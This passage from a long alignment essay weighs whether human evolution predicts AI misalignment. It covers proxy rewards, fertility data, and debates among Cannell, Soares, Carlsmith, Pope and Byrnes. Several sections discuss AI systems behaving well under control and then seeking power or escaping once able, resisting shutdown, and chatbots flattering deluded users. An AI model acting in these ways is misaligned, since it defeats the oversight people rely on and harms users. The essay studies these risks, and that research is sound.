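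In another version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of a 20,000-step life. Agents with the best reward function spent that half running between the boxes and opening them, which looks like play, and were ready when food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly stayed near one box. A proxy could also be too strong. Some other reward functions made agents open the boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

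The second experiment gave a more dramatic result. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm that it could see only when standing on the same square. Whenever it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird planned its moves using a model that it built from experience, but it had no memory of which corridors it had already checked. The researchers combined a reward for eating with a reward for doing things it had not done recently:

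| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best combination | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The figures are averages over 200 simulated environments. The bird that wanted only to eat did far worse than one that moved at random, because its model kept predicting food where it had found food before, and the bird got stuck. The most successful bird gave nearly seven times as much weight to novelty as to eating.

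These results depend on the handicaps the researchers gave their agents. The researchers also chose which features, including novelty, a reward function could use. Singh and colleagues say a major function of such rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. A simple reward for fitness would eventually be enough for an agent with a long enough life in a stable environment, an adequate representation of that environment and a learning method sure to find the best behaviour. Even then, the agent might waste much of its life learning.

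For a limited animal in ancestral conditions, wanting food, warmth and sex may have led to more descendants than wanting descendants would have, so a proxy is not always a failure of the process that produced it. If the same holds for some AI systems, more training on the same tasks would not necessarily remove a proxy, since the proxy may be part of why the system does well. In the simulations, the researchers selected reward functions and gave them to the agents, so the results apply most directly to a developer who chooses the reward. The simulations did not test whether a network trained on one reward forms a different goal by itself.

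### How a good proxy fails

A proxy that helped in one environment can do harm in another. If the worm always came back to the same corridor, the novelty-loving bird would probably waste much of its time in the empty ones. In living things, biologists call this *evolutionary mismatch*, and it is a form of distribution shift. Novelty alone doesn't cause a mismatch. People's eyes work well in offices, because light still behaves as it did in the past. According to Tooby and Cosmides, a change matters if it affects something the adaptation relied on.

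The taste for sweetness helped people reproduce because sweet foods contained energy, and people who found more energy were more likely to survive and have children. Sucralose tastes sweet but supplies no energy. Cheap sugar does supply energy, but people in rich countries are more likely to suffer from too many calories than too few, so extra energy no longer makes them more likely to survive and have children. In his essay, Yudkowsky describes how wanting chocolate can lead to getting fat, having fewer dates and reproducing less, although he gives no data for the later steps.

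Someone who replaces sugar with sucralose may well be better off, even though her taste for sweetness no longer leads her to energy. How much the link between a proxy and what selection tied it to has weakened is therefore a poor measure of the harm the proxy does. Contraception raises a similar question about whether separating sex from offspring does harm.

Proxies can also fail when something stimulates them more strongly than anything did in the past. Yudkowsky gives the example of ice cream, which contains more sugar, fat and salt than any ancestral food. Preferring ever richer food did no harm when even the richest food available was worth eating. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found a similar response in herring gull chicks, which peck at a red spot on a parent's bill to get food. They pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands. An AI system with a learned goal might similarly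 prefer an extreme version of what it encountered in training, one that nobody had a chance to test.

People can resist a drive when they know that conditions have changed. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest treating an urge, such as the urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter, as evidence of what worked for one's ancestors, and discounting it where the odds are different. But knowing this doesn't remove the urge. Engineers can speed up an agent's learning with a *shaping reward*, a temporary hint that doesn't change which behaviour is best and whose influence fades as the agent learns. Singh and colleagues note that such a hint would not have been enough for their bird, which needed to keep exploring all its life. Drives also persist rather than fade, which is useful until the environment changes.

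### Systems that already understand the objective

Giving an AI system the goal its developers intend is much easier if the system already has a good concept of what they want when they begin to reward it. Natural selection had no existing concept of descendants to attach a motive to, whereas developers can describe what they want in words the system understands. Training might still attach the system's motivation to a related concept, such as the user's approval, but it would not have to build the right concept from scratch.

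The delay in feedback is harder to remove. A developer who trains a system to give business advice may not be able to wait a year to see how the business does, so she rewards advice that looks good to an expert today. This is reward misspecification, and training would favour advice that impresses experts even if the system fully understood that she wants the business to succeed.

Understanding a goal is also different from knowing how to reach it. Samuelson and Swinkels's agent needs no taste for eating only if her estimates are right when she is undecided, which requires far more than having the concept of reproduction. Page's point about how much calculation decisions can require also applies here. Even a very large network can't work out every consequence of every action, so a system with the right goal would still need shortcuts.

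Some agents can use a shortcut without valuing it for its own sake. A person who wants to be healthy can adopt a rule against eating after dinner and drop it when her doctor gives her a good reason. The agent in the model can't do this, because her taste for eating is fixed and she doesn't treat her own cravings as information. A capable AI system may be able to use a proxy as an instrumental goal and give it up when it stops working. The model's case for fixed proxies is therefore strongest for agents that can't revise their own rules of thumb.

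The model also suggests that a proxy's value depends on how much the agent knows. In another example, the best extra value for choosing an option falls from at least 1 to 2/3 as the agent's signal about that option improves from useless to perfect, while her signal about the alternative stays useless. Samuelson and Swinkels find this pattern intuitive, but they also give a counterexample. If something similar holds in AI training, proxies should be less useful to systems that understand more. A proxy that a system picked up early might still survive if it did no harm in training, because nothing would push the system to lose it.

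We can't tell from adult humans whether that would happen. Biologists only worked out the concept of inclusive fitness in the twentieth century, so selection has had almost no time to act on minds that have it.

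## How far people depart from reproductive fitness, and how much that matters

In the usual version of the evolution analogy, inclusive fitness was the goal of natural selection, and people fall short of it. Some critics deny that selection had a goal. Others accept the goal but think people meet it rather well. Writers also disagree about how much harm an AI system would do if it similarly fell short of the goal it was trained for.

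### Whether selection had a target

Suppose a breeder owns 100 moths and likes pale ones. One gene that affects their colour has a pale version and a dark version. Thirty-six moths carry two pale copies, 48 carry one of each, and 16 carry two dark copies. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each parent passes on 100 copies, the 120 pale copies become 5,400 and the 80 dark ones become 2,600. The pale version's fitness, the number of copies passed on per original copy, is therefore 45, and the dark version's is 32.5.

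The breeder was selecting for pale moths, not for fitness, and the two numbers measure how strongly he favoured them. Some critics of the analogy think the same is true in the wild, where birds do the selecting. Dark peppered moths became common when soot blackened English cities, because they were harder to see, and pale ones came back when the air cleared. On this view, selection favoured dark moths and then pale ones, and "fitness" is a name for how well the favoured colour was doing at the time. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) gives this view some support. It compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each one amounts to a measure of the intensity of selection.

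Selection doesn't always raise average fitness either. Among bushes that produce a lot of fruit, a few might evolve trunks, shade their neighbours and take over. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another and spend energy on wood, so they produce less fruit than the bushes did.

The critics are optimistic about AI because selection did consistently favour some things, such as caring for one's children, and most people still care for theirs. Rewarding an AI for the same thing throughout training is more like this kind of selection, so the critics expect the resulting goal to last at least as well.

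Defenders of the analogy reply that cause and effect are reversed between the two moth stories. The breeder's taste came first, and the fitness numbers followed from it. In the wild, a colour spread because it helped moths survive and reproduce. This advantage explains both the change to dark and the change back, so it describes what selection favoured better than either colour does. Similarly, when a program learns the board game Go by playing against other versions of itself, a tactic may win at first and fail once the opponents learn to counter it, but the program is rewarded for winning throughout.

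The critics answer that this program can represent a winning position from the start, whereas our ancestors had no concept of fitness. That difference helps explain why people lack the goal, but it doesn't show that selection favoured nothing. The analogy survives the objection because it needs only a process that kept some variants and discarded others by a fairly steady test, and a mind that came to want something else. At least one critic accepts that a drive can outlast the conditions that made it useful, but rejects the stronger claim that the human case gives good reason to expect an AI system's behaviour to depart unrecognisably far from its intended goal. To judge that claim, we need to know how far people have departed from fitness.

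*Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* also questions the choice of humans as the example. Evolution produced bacteria and trees too, and they arguably make up more of life than people do. But the comparison with AI is about systems that plan, and a bacterium has no plans that could conflict with its fitness.

### How many children people have

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at current birth rates. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world's rate at about 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population steady where few children die. Statistics Korea reported a rate of 0.75 for South Korea in 2024. At that rate, and without migration, each generation would be a little over a third the size of the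 one before.

Low fertility is most common in countries where food is plentiful and nearly all children survive, so food shortages can't explain it. In the mid-twentieth century, married women among the Hutterites, a religious farming community in North America, had about ten children each. The average woman today has about a quarter as many. Many people couldn't raise ten children, but most South Koreans could probably raise two.

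People want to have children and look after them, so children aren't just an accidental result of wanting sex. A desire for sex alone was never enough to produce surviving descendants, because a baby needs years of care. In a 2022 survey of adults in Michigan by Zachary Neal and Jennifer Watling Neal, about 22% neither had children nor wanted any, and most of the rest were parents or hoped to be.

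People also limited their families long before modern contraception. The anthropologists Bugos and McCarthy recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, parents disposed of about a fifth of their children. Foragers, who have to carry their infants and feed them for many years, tend to have smaller families than farmers, whose children start working early. Some critics of the analogy conclude that people evolved a flexible way of weighing children against other things, and that it still works as it always did. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers.

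This evidence counts against the simple story that the pill broke an ancient link between sex and babies. But it doesn't show that small families serve fitness today. A forager who tries to carry two infants may lose both, so she may leave more descendants by raising only one. Parents in a rich country rarely face that choice. Small families could still serve their fitness if having fewer children makes each child richer, and richer children then have more children of their own.

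### Whether wealth still brings descendants

Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this idea in 2012 with records of about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They compared the social and economic success of these people's descendants with the number of descendants. Having few children and having a high social position each predicted more successful descendants across four generations. The benefit of a small family was greatest for people who were already well off.

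Neither of them predicted more descendants. The number of children a person had strongly predicted the number of later descendants, and people who had fewer children did not make up the difference through richer grandchildren. In this group, parents who kept their families small had higher-status descendants but lower long-term fitness. The records come from one country and can't establish causation. Four generations may also be too few to detect a benefit that appears only in a rare disaster, when wealthy families might be the ones that survive. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence available, and it counts against the idea that modern parents are, despite appearances, maximizing their number of descendants.

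Other studies find that people with higher incomes still have more children, at least among men. Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet reported in 2008 that, among British people born in a single week of 1958, men with higher incomes had more children, mainly because men with low incomes were more likely to have none. Women with higher incomes had fewer children. Martin Kolk used Swedish registers to study people born between 1940 and 1970, and reported in 2022 that men with higher lifetime incomes had more children in every birth cohort. Women with higher lifetime incomes had fewer children in the older cohorts but more in the younger ones.

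These results are compatible with the study by Goodman and her colleagues. A good income may help a man find a partner, and fathers may work longer hours because they have children to support. Neither explanation requires men to want as many descendants as their money could support. Nettle and Pollet also compared several societies and found that the link between men's wealth and their number of children was weakest in industrial countries and strongest in subsistence societies where men often have several wives. The pursuit of wealth is still somewhat linked to reproduction, but apparently less closely than in many earlier societies.

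### Three ways to keep score

People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether humans are a success or a failure by evolution's standard, because they measure different things:

| Measure | Question | How people score |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Are there many copies of human genes? | Very well so far |
| Intention | Do people want to spread their genes? | Badly, with rare exceptions |
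| Share of attainable fitness | How do people's descendants compare in number with those they could have had? | Badly in rich countries |

Cannell defends the population measure in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. On this measure, he estimates that humans have done over 10,000 times better than a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of extinct intelligent species, and there are none. However, the lack of ruins may only mean that intelligence is rare. Cannell also accepts that nobody would be here to discuss this if our own ancestors had stopped reproducing.

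In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* he also argues from outcomes. Human brains have been remaking the world to suit their own goals for about 10,000 years. If those goals had been badly at odds with fitness, this should have left fewer copies of human genes, but it left far more. He does not think it matters that many individuals leave no children, since in many species only a few individuals reproduce. Others who share his optimism point out that natural selection has kept animals' brains working for their genes for some 540 million years.

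One difficulty is that selection within a species favours a gene's share of the population and not the total. Suppose that carriers of a certain gene have 5% more offspring than non-carriers living alongside them, but that the gene also harms everyone nearby. If p is the share of people who carry it, everyone's number of offspring falls by a factor of 1 − 0.2p. The harm is the same for carriers and non-carriers, so the ratio of carriers to non-carriers still grows by 5% each generation. Once everyone carries the gene, a population that used to be stable changes each generation by a factor of

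1.05 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.84

Selection causes the population to shrink by 16% per generation. Cannell replies that selection also acts between groups and species, so genes that shrink a population eventually lose. His critic accepts that this kind of selection happens but thinks it is much weaker than selection within a species. If the critic is right, selection wasn't quite favouring a large population.

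The population measure also gives odd results for other species. A commenter on Cannell's post suggests measuring success by total body mass, and notes that cattle then beat humans. Cattle score well because people breed them for food, so a species can succeed by this measure even when its members' goals contribute almost nothing.

Human goals have increased the human population, but perhaps only temporarily. TechneMarke, Cannell's opponent in the dialogue, argues that people develop technology because it helps with nearly anything they want, and that better farming and medicine raised the population while people pursued other goals. He would judge what people want for its own sake by what they do once they no longer need the intermediate steps. Cannell objects that calling humanity's reproductive success temporary assumes the future decline that TechneMarke needs to prove. TechneMarke answers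 that people's stated intentions are already evidence, and few people say they want to maximize copies of their genes.

In *Have we really forsaken natural selection*, Katja Grace admits that people who cared only about spreading their genes would now be having families of fifty. But she thinks that natural selection in its broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas, tools and rocks as well as genes. Humanity would be a great success by that standard, she argues, because it has a decent chance of spreading to other galaxies and lasting a very long time. Commenters reply that selection doesn't favour groups for lasting, and will favour individuals whose share of a group grows even if they drive the group to extinction. Another says that people would want to survive whatever their goals, because survival helps with nearly all of them. Grace's standard would give an AI developer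 little reassurance, since a system could be good at surviving without doing what the developer intended.

### What people want, and what they could have had

Soares and other defenders of the analogy put more weight on intention. They accept that people love their children but deny that they do so for the sake of their genes. If your children could move their minds into computers and leave their DNA behind, you might worry about whether the procedure was safe, but you probably wouldn't feel that everything valuable about them had been lost with their DNA.

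In another thought experiment, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that does the same biological job better, for example by finding safe places with plenty of food. They would also make up for any loss in your attractiveness to partners. Someone who wanted only fitness would accept, but most people would refuse. These examples suggest that fitness isn't what people are ultimately after, though they don't measure how much fitness people give up in practice, because nobody can offer such a trade.

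Sperm donation is closer to a real offer. A man can have biological children through a clinic without raising or paying for them. If men wanted above all to spread their genes, they would compete and pay to donate. Instead, clinics in many countries pay or compensate donors, and TechneMarke notes that men are only rarely very interested. The eager donors Cannell mentions are exceptions. Women's reluctance to donate eggs is weaker evidence, because egg donation requires hormone injections and a medical procedure.

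A person can also have many children and still have far fewer than they could have had. Cannell mentions Elon Musk as someone who is on course for very high fitness but doesn't seem to be consciously pursuing it. TechneMarke asks how many sperm donations Musk could make if he tried. Cannell considers the question irrelevant, because selection depends on how many children people have, not on why they didn't have more. He is right about the spread of genes, but anyone who wants to know what a mind is aiming at has to consider the options it turned down.

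One man could father hundreds of children by sperm donation, but all men couldn't do so at once, since every child also needs a mother. The Hutterites are a more realistic standard for what a whole population could attain, and by that standard people in rich countries have only a small fraction of the children they could.

The premise that human minds do not aim at inclusive fitness holds if we judge by what people intend. Cannell has a fair point against the later premise, that a gap between goals will have serious consequences, because the gap hasn't yet stopped the human population from growing enormously.

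### How the verdict could change with time

Judged by population, humans will probably look successful for decades. The United Nations expects the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and then slowly fall. But the share of attainable reproductive fitness that people achieve has already fallen far. Someone who looks only at total population may therefore notice the change in people's behaviour several generations after it began.

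Selection could also reverse the decline. If a wish for many children runs in families, whether through genes or upbringing, people who have it will become more common. Suppose 1% of people belong to a group whose women have four children each, while other women have 1.6. If all the children stay in the group, its ratio to everyone else grows by a factor of 2.5 each generation, and it makes up half the population after about five generations. But if half of the group's children leave and adopt everyone else's habits, the group never grows beyond about a sixth of the population.

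Commenters on Cannell's post disagree about which of these is more realistic. One expects selection to correct the problem, perhaps by making people love having children more than they enjoy sex. Another replies that culture now changes faster than genes, and that no community is fully immune to outside influence.

The possibility of later correction is only partly reassuring for AI. Selection can correct a species because some of its members keep reproducing as before. Developers can retrain a system that has gone wrong, but only if they notice the problem and the system can't stop them.

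### How bad a loose fit would be

Defenders of the analogy think it would be a disaster if AI systems cared about human welfare only as much as people care about fitness. People kept the parts of reproduction they enjoyed and looked for ways to avoid the rest, without setting out to harm their fitness. A powerful AI system might similarly keep whatever it liked about human life and discard what people value most. If people objected, the system might understand the objection and have no reason to care, just as few people would stop using condoms on learning that natural selection favors having more babies.

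Cannell is less optimistic than usual about a scenario in which a single medieval person takes over the world by magic and remakes it to suit himself. He puts the chance that the result would still score reasonably well on fitness at 50% to 90%, and says the AI equivalent would carry a high risk of doom. He thinks that AI scenario is unlikely because he expects many AI systems to share power, and their different errors to cancel out as they do in a large human population.

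The cancelling depends on the errors being different. If N systems have equally large errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The average error of a million systems is almost zero if their errors are uncorrelated, but if the correlation is 0.5, the variance of that average never falls below half the variance for one system, however many systems there are. Systems trained on similar data by similar methods may well share errors, and copies of one system would share nearly all of them. So Cannell and Soares disagree partly about how many independent systems there will be, which can't be answered from the history of human reproduction.

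Another, more general argument is that small errors become disastrous when a system pursues its goal hard enough. Suppose that a good future needs two ingredients, x and y, and that people's value for it is √(xy). If 100 units of resources are split evenly, the value is 50. An AI system values the two almost equally, at 1 for each unit of x and 0.9 for each unit of y. If it can move only 10 units from the even split, it chooses 60 of x and 40 of y, and people still get 98% of the best possible value. If it has the same goal but can move all the resources, it puts all 100 units into x, and people get nothing.

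But the size of the loss also depends on the form of the error. If the system instead maximized x^0.55 × y^0.45, it would choose 55 and 45 however powerful it was, and people would get 99.5% of the best possible value. A small error can do little harm even at full power, so anyone who predicts disaster has to explain why the errors of real systems would be the harmful kind.

### Carlsmith's case for tolerance

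Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, thinks the theoretical arguments for this fragility need more rigour. He grants, however, that if an AI system has long-term goals for the world that aren't "exactly right" and pursues them to the limit, the result will be roughly worthless to people. But he argues that developers don't need to build such a system, only systems that follow instructions safely, which means without resisting shutdown or seizing power. He published the essay in November 2025, shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, and says he speaks only for himself.

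Carlsmith's argument depends on the difference between judging actions and pursuing outcomes. An honest person usually rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action possible. He compares this to recognizing cats in photographs. An image classifier can make mistakes that no human would make and still be right about nearly every new photograph. Searching for the image it rates most cat-like is a harder test, because the search will tend to find oddities in how it recognizes cats.

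Carlsmith then imagines a system that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some other cases. The system might still refuse to lie whenever a lie would be dangerous. Two people's ideas of honesty also differ in strange hypothetical cases, and that doesn't make either of them a liar. For a disaster to follow, the system would have to misjudge a dangerous situation it actually meets and seek power as a result. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares do not do enough to show that strange motivations will cause both the mistake and the power-seeking.

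He applies the same point to contraception. Condoms revealed that people don't want what selection favoured, and new technology can similarly reveal that the world an AI system would most like differs from the one we would. But that difference alone doesn't mean the system will disobey instructions. He also thinks that suitable tests on our distant ancestors would have shown quite clearly that they didn't value reproductive fitness for its own sake. Developers can run such tests on AI systems, although natural selection involved none.

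Carlsmith concedes that companies will want some systems that pursue real-world results over years, and that such a system has a reason to look for ways around its constraints. For example, a system that refuses to lie may find a route to power that involves no lies. A constraint that is too weak will give way when the stakes are high, while one that is too strong may make the system too cautious to be useful. He is also very worried that a system might behave well in tests in order to gain power later. Strange motivations make all these problems harder, because people can't easily predict how the system will act in a new situation.

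A particular problem is that a system may behave well while it can't do serious harm, then behave differently once it can. A commenter on the essay points out that a system that wanted only reward would behave well while its developers could control it, and that nobody should be surprised if it stopped once it could escape. If so, good behaviour under control is weak evidence of how a system would behave without it. Carlsmith hopes to make the change between the two situations smaller by keeping options for harm away from a system while its abilities grow, and by testing it again at each new level of ability.

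He is most optimistic about systems of intermediate ability. People can still restrict these systems' options and check their work, and he hopes the systems will help with the research needed to make stronger ones safe. For full superintelligence, he still wants to avoid relying on strange motivations at all, and he calls the prospect "extremely scary".

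## How AI training differs from evolution

The argument from evolution assumes that AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that led people to want things other than fitness. The AI researcher Quintin Pope disputes this in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Natural selection adjusts genes, which build a brain that then learns for decades without further adjustment from selection. Gradient descent directly adjusts the network that produces the AI's behaviour. Pope argues that this difference explains both why people don't want what selection favoured and why human abilities grew so suddenly. If he is right, neither fact is a reason to expect the same of AI.

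### A learner inside a slower process

In most animal species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Selection changes the population's genes slightly, and the next generation starts learning from the beginning. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, while an adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify each connection. They influence how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and experience shapes much of the rest.

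The training code is the closest thing in AI to a genome, because it sets how a network learns and what reward it learns from. The weights are more like the connections in a brain, because they store what the network has learned. Gradient descent changes the weights directly and developers keep the result, whereas a baby does not inherit the connections its parents' brains formed through learning.

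Pope estimates how much learning selection leaves to the brain. He assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

Pope puts the number of updates the brain makes in the time natural selection makes one at about 1.2 billion. People can also teach some of what they know to the next generation. Even if culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns, that equals about 126,000 brain updates. Pope therefore estimates that culture advances around 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

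Nobody has measured the inputs to Pope's comparison. It also treats one brain update as equal to one round of selection, although a round of selection tests many genetic variants across a whole population. And much of what a brain learns, such as how to walk, duplicates what every other brain learns. Pope thinks a brain update is probably worth more than a round of selection. His conclusion can hold despite large errors, because even if culture kept only one part in 10 million of what brains learn, it would still be over 100 times faster than genetic change.

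### Why human abilities jumped

Pope uses these numbers to answer Soares, who expects AI systems to go through a "sharp left turn" in which their abilities suddenly outgrow their alignment. Pope argues that individual brains improved fairly smoothly as they became larger or more efficient, but that this led to little progress while each brain's knowledge died with it. Once people could pass on a useful amount of knowledge, human progress sped up enormously because it began to depend on learning, which is much faster than evolution.

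So the jump came from ending a huge waste, and Pope thinks AI developers have no comparable waste to end. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, instead of spreading it over millions of small runs and throwing away what each one learned. Pope mentions a method that nests one learning process inside another and used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer one. He says later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation.

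Developers also discard earlier work when they train each new model from scratch, but they lose little by doing so because each leading model uses far more computation than the last. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or 1/9 of the newest model's computation. Even perfect reuse of all that work would be like training the newest model for about 11% longer.

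Pope says a developer would have to do three strange things to repeat the human jump for the same reasons: deliberately create an inner learner whose own objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process has, and let it run unsupervised. One critic replies that these conditions are stronger than necessary. An inner learner that arises by accident is no safer than a deliberate one, the critic argues, and it might need to be only somewhat better than the outer process. Things may also go wrong with supervision in place if it is too weak.

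### Old minds in a new world, or new minds

Pope thinks it is a mistake to treat the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment, as people who use the evolution analogy often do. Brains keep learning throughout life, so a person raised in the Stone Age and a person raised in a modern city are the results of two training runs on different data, whereas an AI system that behaves well in tests and badly in use is one trained network in two situations. Two separately trained systems will usually differ more than one system does between two situations, so the human case may make AI systems look less stable than they are.

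Learning within a lifetime explains a taste for ice cream quite well. A child eats some for the first time, the sugar and fat activate reward circuits in her brain, and she learns to want more. Her brain didn't exist in the Stone Age, so it can't be misapplying something it learned then. On this view, developers should simply avoid rewarding AI systems for behavior they don't want.

However, newborn babies already prefer sweet liquids to plain water. The circuits behind that preference evolved in the ancestral environment and work the same way in the modern one, so they are an old system in a new environment, even if the child as a whole is not. They also serve as the child's reward function. This makes the sweet tooth a better example of reward misspecification than of inner misalignment, because the child wants roughly what her brain rewards, but that reward no longer matches what is good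 for her to eat.

In a forum comment restating the example, Yudkowsky writes that ancestral diets reliably supplied plenty of certain micronutrients, so humans didn't need a taste for them, and people now enjoy ice cream that lacks them. A reward function for an AI system could similarly leave out something that was always present when its designers tested it. Starting a new training run with the same incomplete reward wouldn't help. Developers also can't withhold reward from bad behaviour that they fail to recognize. Many of them assign rewards using a second network trained to predict human ratings, and they don't know exactly which behaviour that network will rate highly.

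Contraception is a harder case for Pope. Many of the women who first took the pill in the 1960s had grown up without it, so they carried desires formed in one situation into another, much as a trained network carries what it learned into deployment. But their brains had probably never rewarded them for having descendants as such. The rewards were more likely pleasure, closeness and approval, which sex without pregnancy still provided. So the pill revealed a gap between what selection favoured and what brains reward, rather than a learner whose goals had diverged from its own reward.

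Under Pope's description, the human case is therefore not evidence of how far a single trained system drifts when its surroundings change. There is still a gap between fitness and the rewards that selection built into humans, and developers could leave a similar gap between their intentions and the rewards they use. The critic of Pope's three conditions adds that AI companies will keep training new systems on new data. If the outcome depends so heavily on the details of each run, good behaviour in today's systems is weaker evidence of how their successors will behave.

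### The exploding cars

Pope compares evolution to a car maker called EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes blow up. A rival that wants to build reliable cars investigates and finds that insane space clowns run EVO-Inc. and use armed landmines as hubcaps. The rival can learn almost nothing from this, because it never planned to use landmines and there is no general "explodeyness" that affects all car makers. It may still need to stop fuel tanks from catching fire in a crash, but EVO-Inc.'s crash data would be a bad guide. The data might lead the rival to put armour between the driver and the wheels, which wouldn't prevent a fuel tank fire.

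If we know what caused a failure, and know that a new case lacks that cause, the failure gives us no reason to expect another. Pope concludes that nobody should refer to evolution when forecasting the pace of AI development, even as an illustration.

The same critic objects that this rule would exclude almost every historical comparison. The critic also imagines a different history, in which civilization developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously planned their lives around genetic fitness. AI researchers would surely have found that history reassuring, so the actual one should worry them at least a little.

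The objection is sound for someone who knows only the outcome. If they also know for certain what caused it, and that the cause doesn't apply to AI, the outcome adds no evidence. Most people are somewhere in between. The reader in the earlier calculation, who saw an even chance that evolution was irrelevant, raised her estimate from 30% to about 36%. If Pope persuades her that the chance of irrelevance is 80%, her estimate rises only to about 32%.

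Another critic doubts that anyone understands the human jump well enough to apply the rule. Pope's explanation only works if earlier animals had no good way to pass on what they learned. But many young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams that their offspring can use. In two areas of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs a hand action and when it sees another individual perform it. If animals already had this much machinery for copying, it is odd that such a large benefit remained for humans to gain.

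This critic suggests that culture may instead have been a second evolutionary process, which ran on human brains and led to discoveries such as fire, trade and symbolic language. It could have needed a lucky start. For example, if repeating one exact string of 128 bits let a person cast a spell that raised fitness by 50%, our ancestors might have been able to copy strings of that length for ages without gaining anything until one of them hit on the right string. Modern children are unusually good at learning from adults, but this talent may be a result of culture rather than its cause, because human genes have been adapting to culture for something like ten thousand generations.

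A commenter answers that beaver dams don't improve from one generation to the next, and that watching how something is done doesn't teach an animal why it works. Simple arithmetic shows why this difference could matter. Suppose each generation loses a fraction d of the knowledge it inherits and adds one unit. The total levels off at 1/d units, so a group that loses half its knowledge each generation ends up with 2 units, one that loses 10% with 10, and one that loses 1% with 100. A gradual improvement in copying could therefore have little effect for a long time and then a very large one, even in a species that had always copied. Much of Pope's account still holds, but a jump doesn't require all the extreme conditions he lists.

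A commenter on Pope's post raises another difficulty. Human abilities jumped again after people took up farming, when culture was already very old, so the start of cultural transmission can't have set off that second jump.

### What developers can do that selection could not

Developers choose an AI system's training data, decide which behaviour to reward, test the result, and retrain or discard the system if they dislike what they find. They can also look inside the network, although they understand only part of what they see there. During human evolution, by contrast, nobody chose what children would experience, and natural selection did not correct a person's brain when it learned something that lowered that person's fitness.

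*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay that responds to Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that AI training is more like breeding animals than like evolution. Breeders shaped dogs among people, where the dogs would live. Compared with wolves, dogs have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The essay doesn't claim that a superintelligent dog would be safe. Such a dog might want a world full of happy dogs and ideal owners, and decide that real humans fell short of that ideal.

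Gradient descent is also more precise than breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful variant to appear, while gradient descent computes how to change each weight. Another advantage, according to the essay, is that language models already have the relevant human concepts.

But a system can have a concept without being motivated by it. The essay's example is a chatbot talking to a distressed user with an irrational belief. Training can teach the chatbot to recognize the problem and gently guide the user back towards reality. Chatbots sometimes encourage the delusion instead, because training has also rewarded them for being enjoyable to talk to.

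The lack of a concept may also explain less about the human case than it seems to. Our ancestors had never heard of genes, but they knew what grandchildren were. A strong desire for as many grandchildren as possible would have matched fitness far better than desires for comfort, status and novelty do, yet in most people those other desires are stronger. One possible reply is that each child has to learn what a grandchild is, so genes would need some way to find that concept in a brain wired by experience. Gradient descent doesn't have this difficulty, because it can directly adjust the links between a concept and behaviour. Experiments on trained models would have to show whether it forms the right links.

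### Engineers in evolution's place

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) proposes a different biological analogy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and reason about as broadly as a person. He compares the genome to the code that engineers write, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained system. He compares evolution to the engineers and their research field.

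Byrnes expects people to keep designing learning algorithms themselves. Automated search is good at finding programs that are very complicated but take little compute to run, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms usually work by fairly simple principles but take a lot of compute, and a single trial can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. So he thinks developers are unlikely to reach AGI by using blind search to create a whole learning mind, which is how evolution produced ours.

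An intelligent designer can still produce unintended goals. A designer on the African savannah 100,000 years ago who wanted people to have many descendants might have given them pain so that they would avoid injury, a taste for sugar and an urge to explore. She might then have tested the design where they lived, adjusted it and left. If she came back today, she would find people taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them and exploring imaginary landscapes from their bedrooms. Each drive was a sensible choice, but she would have struggled to predict this behavior.

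Much of the trouble in evolution's case comes from the lack of continued correction, whereas developers can keep correcting an AI system for as long as it lets them. Under Byrnes's mapping, developers still face both reward misspecification and inner misalignment. Byrnes says that inner alignment is very difficult whether or not AGI arises in an evolution-like way, and that he has no idea which way would be safer.

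### Selection acting directly on brains

AI training and evolution differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference accounts for people's lack of interest in fitness. A thought experiment by Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, helps to separate them. Suppose that human technology stays at its present level and selection continues for a vastly longer time, now that people understand the process acting on them. Carlsmith asks who would come to dominate:

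- people who value inclusive fitness for its own sake
- people who value something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible
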